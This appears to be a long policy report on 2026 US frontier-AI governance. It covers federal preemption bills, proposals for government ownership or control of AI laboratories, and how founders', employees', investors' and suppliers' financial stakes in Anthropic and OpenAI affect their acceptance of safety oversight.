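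Khan warned that OpenAI's blueprint could override state laws before the federal system was working. The FRONTIER Act has this fault because its ban on state rules has no delayed start, while large developers would have a year to publish their federal safety plans. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of the ban. A company might therefore not have to publish a safety plan under either system for up to a year. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state duty in force until the federal one replaced it.

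Trahan now seems to be moving away from Obernolte, her Republican partner. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she is rewriting the bill to override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. Her version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and she may go ahead without him. The changes would please the states and most safety groups, but they would give up the override of stronger state laws, which Republicans and the companies wanted most.

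*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and perhaps a vote of the full House in December. By early December members had still not agreed on preemption. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed before the new Congress begins in January.

*House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against a dangerous model. The bill conflicts with the FRONTIER Act, which would reserve such orders for the Secretary of Commerce. Democrats have not settled which committees should handle AI, and some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special panel because it would take work away from them. The states face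 fewer obstacles. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and New York's law takes effect days before the new Congress meets.

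## Government ownership or control of the laboratories

None of these bills would change who owns a frontier developer. Other proposals would, and people call nearly all of them nationalisation, though they have four different things in mind:

- *Absorption.* The government launches its own AI project and the companies merge into it.
- *Rescue.* The government takes over companies that have failed on the market and runs them as public bodies.
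- *Shareholding.* The government takes part of a company's stock and leaves the managers in charge.
- *Control without ownership.* The government dictates important decisions through contracts, security rules and legal powers, while investors keep their shares. This also goes by the name of soft nationalisation.

Forms of government ownership and control differ widely in price and in their effect on safety. A small shareholding could bring in money without giving officials access to the laboratory. An order to hold back a dangerous model would cost the Treasury almost nothing.

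### A Manhattan Project for AI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in spring 2024, wrote the best-known scenario in which the government absorbs the laboratories. That June, in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that Washington would appear inattentive until AI made a few more leaps in ability. The government would then be "at the helm", and the leading laboratories would merge "voluntarily", a word he put in sceptical quotation marks. He expected Congress to find trillions of dollars for chips and electricity. According to Dubach in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Aschenbrenner expected all this in 2027 or 2028.

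Aschenbrenner favored government control mainly because he doubted that a start-up could keep its models from Chinese spies and thought that elected officials, rather than a chief executive, should command such a powerful technology. He wanted laboratories guarded as closely as the B-21 bomber. Dubach points out that in the same essay Aschenbrenner calls himself a big believer in the private sector who would "almost never" want heavy government involvement. Aschenbrenner considers superintelligence the exception. He also allowed for an arrangement short of a formal takeover, in which the companies would work for the government much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do.

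In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Under the proposal, which was mostly about procurement, the government would sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies and give their supplies the highest defence priority. Gibbons notes that by February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright was calling the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

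Some technology executives who could lose their companies to nationalisation have also raised the possibility. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* quotes Sam Altman as saying it "might be better if building AGI were a government project". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as a person. Alex Karp, head of the defence software company Palantir, warned that technology companies would bring nationalisation on themselves if they both took people's office jobs and refused to help the military.

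All these plans aim to beat China or to serve the armed forces, and a project built for speed and secrecy would probably be better at meeting those aims than at ensuring safety. The Manhattan Project and the state monopoly that followed it had a poor safety record at Los Alamos and Hanford.

### Taking over companies that fail

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders propose that the government take over the two companies if investors decide they will never make money. They argue that the economics of the business are weak, because a new model is very expensive to train and loses its value within months, while Chinese and open competitors give away models that are only a few months behind.

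Schneier and Sanders would split each AI company in two. Its researchers would work in something like a national laboratory under Congress, and its data centres would become utilities with local or regional owners and regulated prices, like a city waterworks. Executives and investors would get no generous payout. Researchers would earn civil service pay and could leave if they disliked it. Schneier and Sanders point out that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI laboratories.

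The plan has one safety advantage. A public laboratory could aim to make AI useful instead of racing to AGI, and a laboratory that isn't trying to build the most capable model is less dangerous, whoever owns it. But the plan relies on Congress for oversight, and Congress let the weapons sites regulate their own nuclear safety for about forty years before it created even an advisory board.

The government would also take over the companies' losses. Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy* cites a 2025 estimate that companies like OpenAI were burning tens of billions of dollars a year. Schneier and Sanders put the whole federal research portfolio at $200 billion. A laboratory losing $20 billion a year would use up a tenth of it.

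This kind of rescue has a precedent. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve lent the insurer AIG $85 billion, and the government took nearly 80 percent of its stock. A large shareholder sued. In 2015 a judge ruled that the Federal Reserve had no authority to take the shares, but he awarded no damages, because without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and the shares would have been worthless. An appeals court later held that the shareholder had no right to bring the claim. So a government can take over a failing company quite cheaply if the owners have no better offer.

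OpenAI and Anthropic have not reached that point. According to Goble's post *Socialism Promises Equality. Fascism Demands Obedience. Both Oppose Liberty*, which is hostile to all nationalisation, Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at $83, above the range it had expected.

### A share for the public

Senator Bernie Sanders wants AI companies to transfer 50 percent of their stock to the public, while OpenAI has reportedly offered 5 percent. President Trump showed interest in public stakes in the leading laboratories in early June, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* His administration had already taken a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel in 2025, mostly in return for grants that Intel was due to receive anyway.

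A shareholder with 5 percent of a laboratory's stock can vote at the annual meeting but cannot inspect a training run at will. Even half the stock would not necessarily give a government control. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes how a company can issue some shares with one vote and others with 1,000. Suppose a company has 100 shares. The government holds 50 with one vote each, the founders hold one with 1,000 votes, and other investors hold 49 with one vote each. The founders would have 91 percent of the votes and the government less than 5 percent.

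Senator Angus King has objected that the government would be regulating a company whose profits it shared. If a safety order reduced the value of a $1 trillion company by a tenth, the government would lose $50 billion with half the stock, or $5 billion with 5 percent.

Supporters can reply that the government already has a stake in every company's profits through the 21 percent corporate tax, yet regulators still issue costly orders. That is a fair answer for a 5 percent holding but much less convincing for a 50 percent one, especially if the public had come to expect a yearly dividend. The government could reduce the conflict of interest by giving the shares to an independent fund with no vote. The public would then receive a share of the money, but another body would still have to inspect the laboratories.

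### The argument from nuclear weapons

Ivo Daalder, a former US ambassador to NATO, wrote *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?* just after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed the break-ins of 2026. He argues that when people last built something that could destroy them, nuclear weapons, they settled on global regulation and state ownership. He doubts that competing companies or countries will restrain themselves, and he has entertained the idea that the European Union should buy Anthropic.

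The European Union's annual budget is around €190 billion, so the Union would have to borrow several times that amount. The United States could also block the sale, since a federal committee reviews foreign purchases of American companies.

The precedent is also narrower than Daalder suggests. The American government owns the weapons, but since 1954 it has licensed private companies to own reactors. Nuclear history therefore supports state ownership of the most dangerous items and regulation of the rest. That division is hard to apply to AI because the same model can be used for both bookkeeping and theft.

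The journalist Spencer Ackerman goes further in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), calling AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. He opens by claiming that Anthropic thinks a model should be permitted to kill up to 50 people. That is unfair, because 50 deaths is the level of danger at which Anthropic's draft bill would let a judge halt a model, and nothing in the bill makes smaller disasters legal. His better argument concerns secrecy. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, has put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, and outsiders cannot tell whether to believe such forecasts or treat them as advertising. Ownership would let the government find out, but an inspector with a right of entry could do the same at far lower cost.

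Many readers thought Ackerman was asking for a bailout, and one told him about the huge payments France had made for the companies it nationalised in the 1980s. He replied three days later in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that the owners should get nothing and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to take the companies.

### What the law allows

The Defense Production Act would not do what Ackerman wants. Its main power lets the President make a company accept the government's orders and fill them before those of other customers. He can also direct who gets scarce goods such as chips. The Act does not let him take shares or dismiss directors, and its power over orders expressly excludes employment contracts, so he could not use it to make researchers stay in their jobs. The original Act of 1950 let the President requisition some kinds of property, with compensation,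 but Congress let that part lapse in 1953.

It is also doubtful whether the Act could make a company sell a model on the government's terms. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier may normally refuse a priority order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not accept its usual terms of sale. An AI company could argue that a model without its usual restrictions is a product it doesn't sell. The government could answer that the restrictions are only contract terms and that the product is the same. Judges have rarely had to decide such a question about software.

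In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The mills' managers stayed on but worked for the government. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. No statute authorised the seizure, and in 1947 Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents such a power. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is at its weakest when he acts against the will of Congress.

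A president who seized an AI laboratory by executive order would probably lose in court for the same reason. He might argue that a dangerous model is a more urgent problem than a strike, but Truman lost even though the country was at war and its soldiers needed ammunition.

Congress could pass a law to take over a company, but the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Courts normally set this at fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. They disregard any fall in price caused by the takeover plan itself, so a president could not lower the compensation by talking about the plan beforehand. Senator Sanders's proposed transfer of half of a company's stock would raise the same issue, unless Congress could persuade the courts that it was a tax.

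Control costs the government far less than ownership, because the government seldom has to compensate owners when it only restricts what they may do with their property. A developer that had to keep a model off the market for three months could lose billions and would probably receive no compensation, unless the rule left the property worthless.

### What one company would cost

Anthropic's listing allows a rough estimate. Goble reports that the company sold 980 million shares at $83, so the shares it sold were worth:

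980 million × $83 ≈ $81 billion

That is the price of only part of the company. If that part was 10 percent, the whole company was worth about $813 billion at the listing price, and if it was 5 percent, about $1.6 trillion. Schneier and Sanders recall that people were already talking about trillion-dollar valuations for Anthropic and OpenAI in June.

Buying one AI company at $1 trillion would cost slightly more than the roughly $901 billion Congress authorised for national defence in the 2026 fiscal year. OpenAI would probably cost at least another $1 trillion. Google's and Meta's AI laboratories would be even harder to buy because they are parts of much larger businesses. The government would have to separate the laboratories from those businesses or buy search engines and social networks as well.

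The comparison makes the purchase look worse than it is in one way, because the government would own the company afterwards. If it borrowed the $1 trillion at 4.5 percent, the interest would be $45 billion a year, and the company's profits might cover some of that. But much of the company's value depends on its staff, who could resign immediately and would no longer have the prospect of getting rich from its shares. The government could pay the full price and be left with a building, some chips and a model that would be out of date within months.

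### Control without ownership

The Cairo Review expects Washington to increase its control over the companies in stages and to keep them privately owned for as long as it can. First, the government would get information such as test results and incident reports. Next, officials would have a say over training runs, releases and who may use a model. After that, the companies would do secret work for the government and give it priority on their hardware. A formal takeover would come only if these measures failed or a crisis intervened. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn also raises that possibility, referring to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures".

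Defence contractors already operate under much of this regime. Bostrom writes that the government is the main customer of companies such as Lockheed Martin, stations its own employees in their plants, decides who may see secret information and limits foreign shareholders. It usually does not need to own any of their stock.

In June 2026, the government directed Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5, a model the company had judged ready for the public. Anthropic said officials believed somebody had found a way around the model's safeguards but had given it no details. According to The Cairo Review, Amazon's cloud business had reportedly raised the alarm, and cloud providers, intelligence agencies and the White House seem to have improvised the decision. The restriction was temporary. Officials may well have been right about the danger, but nobody had settled who had the authority to decide,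 and Anthropic had no published standard to meet.

This is the main weakness of soft nationalisation as oversight, though it can stop a model faster than several of the bills in Congress could.

### The Department of War and Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Anthropic put its Claude models on classified networks and accepted lawful national security work, except for mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused.

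Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic comply, and also to label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation for suppliers an enemy might exploit. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was essential to national defence and the second that it was a danger to it. In late February the department chose the label, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

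Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026) says that the label would have forced companies including Amazon, Google and Nvidia to cut business ties with Anthropic. The Defense Department's Emil Michael complained in March that a single supplier wanted to "insert their policy preferences in the middle of an operation". A general who depends on software has good reason to worry about that, but the government could have written its own limits into law or bought from someone else, and it knew about the exceptions when it signed its contract with Anthropic.

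Anthropic sued, and in late March a federal judge in San Francisco suspended the label and the ban. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation. In late May the two sides were still in court and in private talks, according to Reason. The break was never complete, and by early June the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos, then Anthropic's most capable model, to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. In September Anthropic joined Trump in signing the White House accord, which did not resolve the dispute over military use.

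The dispute is also the best evidence for the objection that ownership would concentrate too much power. Anthropic could refuse because it was privately owned, had other customers and could go to court. The head of a state laboratory who refused the same order would lose their job. Bostrom prefers regulated private companies to a state project partly for this reason. Under his proposal, the company and the government would both have significant power, which he calls "a kind of dual veto".

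Aschenbrenner replies that American checks and balances have survived more than 200 years of technological upheaval. The Manhattan Project is an awkward precedent for that view. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew it existed, and that Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after Franklin Roosevelt died.

Reason proposes solving the problem in software by training models to refuse orders that violate people's liberty, much as encryption keeps messages private even from the police. But encryption works because the user holds the key, and a government that owned a model could retrain it to follow such orders.

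Some opponents object to government control on principle. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer observes that every major technological revolution has brought calls for central management or state ownership. This pattern is a good reason to be suspicious of such calls, but it does not show which of them were wrong, and few people now think that Congress should have left the atomic bomb to private industry in 1946.

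### Do public facilities follow the rules?

People who want public ownership often assume that a public body will behave better because it doesn't need to make a profit. In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro (2016) tested a similar assumption by comparing public and private facilities that do the same work and must obey the same two laws, the Clean Air Act and the Safe Drinking Water Act.

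Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) describes a sample of more than 3,000 power plants, 1,000 hospitals and 4,200 water utilities, with air pollution records from 2000 to 2011 and water records from 2010 to 2013. Public power plants and hospitals were on average 9 percent more likely than private ones to be violating the Clean Air Act, and 20 percent more likely to have committed the violations that regulators treat as most serious. Public water utilities also broke drinking water rules more often than private ones.

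Regulators were also more lenient with publicly owned facilities that broke the law. According to the researchers' summary for the London School of Economics, public power plants and hospitals were 20 percent less likely than private ones to be fined for violations, and public water utilities were 3 percent less likely to face formal enforcement.

Konisky and Teodoro explain this by incentives. A company can often pass the cost of a new filter on to its customers, while a city manager has to ask politicians for higher charges or taxes. A regulator can threaten to close a company, but it cannot realistically close the Navy. If it fines a public body, the public that the law protects ends up paying. Public bodies also have political support in the legislature. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, kept losing its fight over environmental law at the Tellico Dam until Congress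 exempted the dam.

The differences are modest. If 100 of every 1,000 private plants were breaking the rules, about 109 of every 1,000 public ones would be. The researchers also cite an earlier study of water systems that concluded ownership made little difference, though they think its figures suggest otherwise. Town waterworks are also very different from frontier AI laboratories. For example, an AI project that a president cared about would have no trouble getting money for safety equipment.

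The findings on enforcement probably carry over better, because they match what happened at the nuclear weapons sites, where the Department of Energy could turn away its own safety board. A government that bought an AI laboratory would need a stronger regulator than it needs for private laboratories, but would have less reason to create one.

### Foreign talent, foreign money and Bostrom's alternative

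A state laboratory doing secret work would have trouble keeping its foreign staff, since the United States normally gives security clearances only to its own citizens. The research group MacroPolo estimated that in 2022, slightly more of the leading AI researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in China than in the United States. The Manhattan Project cleared many foreign-born scientists and depended heavily on them, but one of those it let in, Klaus Fuchs, was a Soviet spy.

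Government ownership would also exclude foreign investors, who are central to the alternative proposed by Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence. Under his model, which he calls open global investment, one or more companies would develop AGI, people and governments everywhere could buy shares, and the host government would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them. He thinks rivals such as China might race a little less hard if they owned part of the leading American company, but he admits that this would not make them give up their own projects today.

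He also argues that private ownership would be fairer to the rest of the world. Americans are about 4.2 percent of humanity, so an American state project would exclude the other 95.8 percent. He compares the two systems with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to nearly 1, when one person has everything. If a fraction p of the population shares something equally and everyone else has none of it, the coefficient is:

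G = 1 − p = 1 − 0.042 ≈ 0.96

Bostrom estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide stock ownership. Applying this figure to AI companies assumes that people would own them in the same proportions as they own stocks in general, but founders and early investors hold a large share of these companies. The calculation also treats a vote as equivalent to a share, although a poor American has a vote and may never own stock.

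Internationally owned projects would be more inclusive, and Bostrom considers two models. One is CERN, the European physics laboratory, which many countries fund and run together. The other is Intelsat, a satellite consortium whose members had votes roughly in proportion to their investment. He thinks both would be slow to set up, and that a laboratory with staff from dozens of countries could not easily keep secrets. Neither would prevent competitors, as the Soviet Union showed when it built its own satellite network.

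Bostrom's own plan depends on investors believing that the American government won't expropriate them. The more profitable AI companies became, the more tempting they would be to seize, and he doubts they could protect themselves as defence contractors do, by spreading jobs across many congressional districts. As safeguards, he suggests tax pledges, treaties, foreign holding companies, and keeping data centres and model weights in several countries. He also proposes giving foreign governments cryptographic keys, so that American data centres would shut down unless enough of those governments kept sending their approval.

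Some of these protections would make oversight harder. Each country that stores a copy of the weights is another place to steal them from, and an American inspector would have no right of entry there. Bostrom says the host government should keep its power to block a product or halt development, but investors could claim that a long halt was disguised expropriation, and a treaty might let them take that claim to a tribunal. After the Fukushima accident, Germany ordered its nuclear reactors to close early. The Swedish state company Vattenfall, which owned some of them, brought a claim under an energy investment treaty, and in 2021 Germany agreed to pay it about €1.4 billion. A treaty that protected investors in AI would need an explicit provision that a government owes them nothing when it stops a dangerous model.

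## How equity and profit affect acceptance of oversight

Founders, employees, suppliers and foreign investors would all lose money if a government halted a dangerous model. Critics argue that anyone with valuable AI stock will resist rules that could delay or stop the work, but these groups stand to lose different things and have different ways of resisting.

Founders usually have the largest stakes and often the most votes. Employees may have nearly all their savings in one company, and they can threaten to leave. Outside investors can spread their money across many companies. A pension fund with 1 percent of its assets in an AI company may have more to fear from a disaster that damages its other holdings than from a rule that hurts the AI company. Suppliers of chips and data centres want AI companies to keep computing, whether or not they own shares in those companies.

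### What three measures would cost one employee

Suppose an engineer owns $10 million of stock in an AI company and thinks there is some chance of a disaster that would make it worthless. The government is considering a yearly safety audit, a one-year pause in the company's training runs, and a state buyout at 40 percent below the market price. With invented figures, she would fare like this:

| Measure | Loss on her shares | Fall in the chance of disaster | Value of that fall to her shares | Net effect |
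|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | 0.5 percent, or $50,000 | 1 percentage point | $100,000 | Gains $50,000 |
| One-year pause | 30 percent, or $3 million | 3 percentage points | $300,000 | Loses $2.7 million |
| Buyout | 40 percent, or $4 million | Makes no difference to her | None, because she no longer owns any | Loses $4 million |

Financially, she should welcome the audit and oppose the pause. She would break even on the pause only if it cut the chance of disaster by at least 30 percentage points. She might still support it to reduce her own risk of dying in the disaster. The buyout would cost her the most, but afterwards she would have no shares that later rules could devalue.

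The 30 percent loss assumes that rival companies keep training. If they also had to stop, her company would keep its place in the market and the shares might fall much less. Stock therefore gives people a strong reason to resist a rule that stops only their own company, but a much weaker reason to resist inspections or a pause applied to every company.

### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The sale raised $81.3 billion and a separate private placement another $26 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). About $2 billion of this went to the seven founders, who sold some of their own shares. The price of $83 a share valued the company at around $1.5 trillion. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the value reached about $1.76 trillion by the end of the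 first day and had fallen closer to $1 trillion by 28 November.

The seven founders kept almost all of their stock. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists sales of 3,378,378 shares by each founder, worth about $280 million, or about 1.4 percent of each one's holding. At the listing price, each still owned about $20 billion of stock. Through a company called Founder LLC, they also hold a single special share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters. A majority of the seven decides how to cast that vote, so four people can control it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Their ordinary shares bring the founders' total to about 61 percent of the votes.

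This arrangement protects the founders from outside shareholders who want faster profits, but it does not protect the public from the founders. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that the founders have pledged to give 80 percent of their equity to charity. That would leave each of them with about $4 billion at the listing price. The pledge weakens their selfish motive for wanting a high share price, but a founder who expects the donations to save many lives may care about the price even more.

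The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, is the check on those who do. It can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. It cannot dismiss the chief executive itself (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*), so it would have to work through the directors it chose. The prospectus does not make clear who has the final say on releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law professor quoted in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), found no explicit requirement to defer to the board. He calls the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

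All seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders can together dissolve the trust. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a dispute over whether to delay a model for more tests. The requirement for all seven protects the trust, since any one founder could block its dissolution. But thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust with the employees' support. He says employees get votes on such matters almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, so those who pledged the most shares would be the most able to help overrule the trust. He expects the trustees to provide good corporate governance but doubts that they amount to an AI safety body.

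Because the trust controls the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee. This gives a founder a formal role in nominating directors, although the trust was meant to restrain the founders.

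Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold equity worth an estimated $232 billion, according to NPR, or about $44 million each on average. If that total includes the founders, the average for everyone else is nearer $17 million. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings on the first day of trading, so most of their wealth still depends on the share price. Tallarita expects such stakes to influence how employees judge risks.

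*The suppliers* may matter more than any of them. Anthropic has committed to nearly $900 billion of computing spending, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share*. Spread evenly over ten years, that would be nearly $90 billion a year, more than Anthropic's annualised revenue of $81 billion at the end of October. Many of the contracts require payment whether or not Anthropic uses the machines. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that its agreement with SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX, will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is ready. If a regulator stopped Anthropic from using those machines for a year, Anthropic would still owe about $37 billion.

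Customers mostly pay Anthropic for what they use, while much of its spending is fixed. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports the company's warning that slower growth could leave it short of cash and increase the risk of default. Even a chief executive with no shares would therefore have a reason to avoid a long halt. But Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, before the listing brought in more than $100 billion. With that money and continued sales of its existing models, it could survive a training pause of several months far more easily than a start-up could. Dario Amodei made a similar point on the day of the listing, when he said the money strengthened the company's resolve to do the right thing.

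Amazon and Google are both investors in Anthropic and suppliers to it. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026) values their stakes at about $159 billion and $149 billion, respectively, at the listing price. Their shares carry no general votes, but Anthropic cannot do without the computers they rent to it. These interests do not always make them hostile to safety measures. Amazon reportedly gave a warning about Fable 5 even though doing so put its own investment at risk.

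Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* counts 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page filing. Anthropic warns there that an accident at any AI company could bring "sweeping regulatory responses" that hurt Anthropic's business, and that its public-benefit purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. Companies list such risks largely to prevent shareholders from later suing over an undisclosed danger, so the first warning is not good evidence of hostility to regulation, nor the second of virtue.

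According to thezvi, Anthropic tells investors that its business plan depends on using AI to build better AI, and that it will lose to its rivals otherwise. Several of the proposed laws would put extra controls on that work. He also reads the prospectus as committing Anthropic to outside evaluators but not to slowing down alone. The engineer in the example would prefer a similar arrangement.

### OpenAI's safety committee and its delayed listing

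In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation kept 26 percent of the shares and the right to appoint and remove every director. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object in return for 20 concessions. The most important concession, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), which is critical of the restructuring, is that directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they make safety and security decisions.

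The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also covers the non-profit's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Robert Bartlett of Stanford Law School, quoted in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), thinks the agreement gives it a "pretty active role". A critic quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) calls the non-profit's control "illusory" because he sees no evidence that it has ever imposed its values on the business.

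Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. The conditions in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) required that, within a year, at least two of them, including the safety committee's chair, not sit on the company's board. The chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board. Stokel-Walker reports that Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote. Day to day, the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and the committee has to notice a mistake and step in.

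The two companies have solved different halves of the problem:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the directors | The trust appoints four of seven | The foundation appoints all of them |
| The overseer's financial interest | None | 26 percent of the shares |
| Power to stop a release | Not clearly assigned | The safety committee has it |
| Main weakness | Founders and shareholders can dissolve the trust | Most decisions start with the chief executive, and some overseers also sit on the company's board |

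OpenAI's arrangement looks better as written, because a power to delay one model is easier to use than a power to replace the board. But the foundation has the same conflict of interest that a government would have if it owned shares. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, a safety decision that cut its value by a tenth would cost the foundation $26 billion that it could have spent on charity.

OpenAI filed preliminary listing papers in June 2026, but Sam Altman ruled out a listing that year. He told Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, that there was a lot to do on safety first. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI will not go public this year* (2026) quotes him as calling it "an ill-advised moment to go public". His explanation may be sincere, but the summer's incidents cannot be the whole reason, because the New York Times had reported in June, before the Hugging Face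 intrusion, that OpenAI was leaning towards waiting until 2027. Sceptics cited by Hindustan Times think that OpenAI and Anthropic both had financial reasons to wait because of mounting computing costs. Anthropic went ahead despite facing the same public alarm about safety.

### Stock as a weapon against oversight

Employees who hold stock can put strong pressure on a board, as OpenAI's directors learned in November 2023. The directors dismissed CEO Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft and other investors pressed for his return. A planned share sale that would have let employees cash out some of their equity was at risk. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* counts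 the employees' valuable equity among the pressures on the board.

The case is not clear-cut, because an independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not a concern about AI safety, prompted Altman's dismissal. Employees may also have liked Altman or thought the board had behaved badly, since it gave them almost no explanation. The case still shows that a board with the legal right to act can lose to people who can leave and take the company's value with them.

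OpenAI also used equity to keep former employees quiet. Vox revealed in May 2024 that the company had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and that anyone who refused could lose vested equity, meaning equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had worked on AI policy and forecasting, refused to sign. He said the equity made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth. Altman apologised and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and the company dropped the terms within a week of the report. Even if OpenAI never carried out the threat, it could still discourage former employees from speaking. A regulator would have found it harder to learn about problems at the company, because the people best able to describe them stood to lose millions of dollars if they did.

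Companies and investors have also spent money on politics. Leading the Future, a political fund that favours light national rules over state laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million pledged. Its backers included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It soon announced a campaign against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. This spending fits the critics' prediction. But Anthropic, whose financial interests are similar to OpenAI's, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards.

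The companies' positions on particular bills fit the prediction better. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter bill than the state's present law. It would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down, and would have let the state sue over catastrophic harm. OpenAI opposed the bill. Anthropic was more supportive, but even it asked legislators to limit the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. After they did, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

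A year later, when California was considering the weaker SB 53, OpenAI (2025) wrote to the state recommending that it avoid duplicating other governments' requirements. OpenAI cited a voluntary European code of practice that it intended to sign and its voluntary agreement to let the federal government test its models. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which gives officials no general power to stop a model.

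### People and companies that accepted a cost

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 because he feared that Anthropic and its rivals were building self-improving systems that could destroy humanity. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested, so he gave up a large sum two months before Anthropic's listing would have made the equity easy to sell. Giving up that money is much stronger evidence of sincerity than a statement. On the day of the listing, he joined more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters demanding a ban on AI systems that build their successors.

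One of his colleagues, Drake Thomas, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1 percent better chance of survival. He may well mean it, but he has not faced that choice. Other employees signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Employees give up much less by signing a letter than by resigning, unless the company punishes them or the letter works and the shares fall. In 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies had similarly urged Newsom to sign SB 1047, though several of their employers opposed it.

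These cases show that not everyone with stock resists oversight. They don't show what most shareholders will do, because the people who object most strongly tend to leave. Each resignation leaves the staff slightly more tolerant of the risks and slightly less likely to support the next director who wants to delay a release. Nolan cites former employees who say that Anthropic has at times struggled to keep its safety culture as it has grown.

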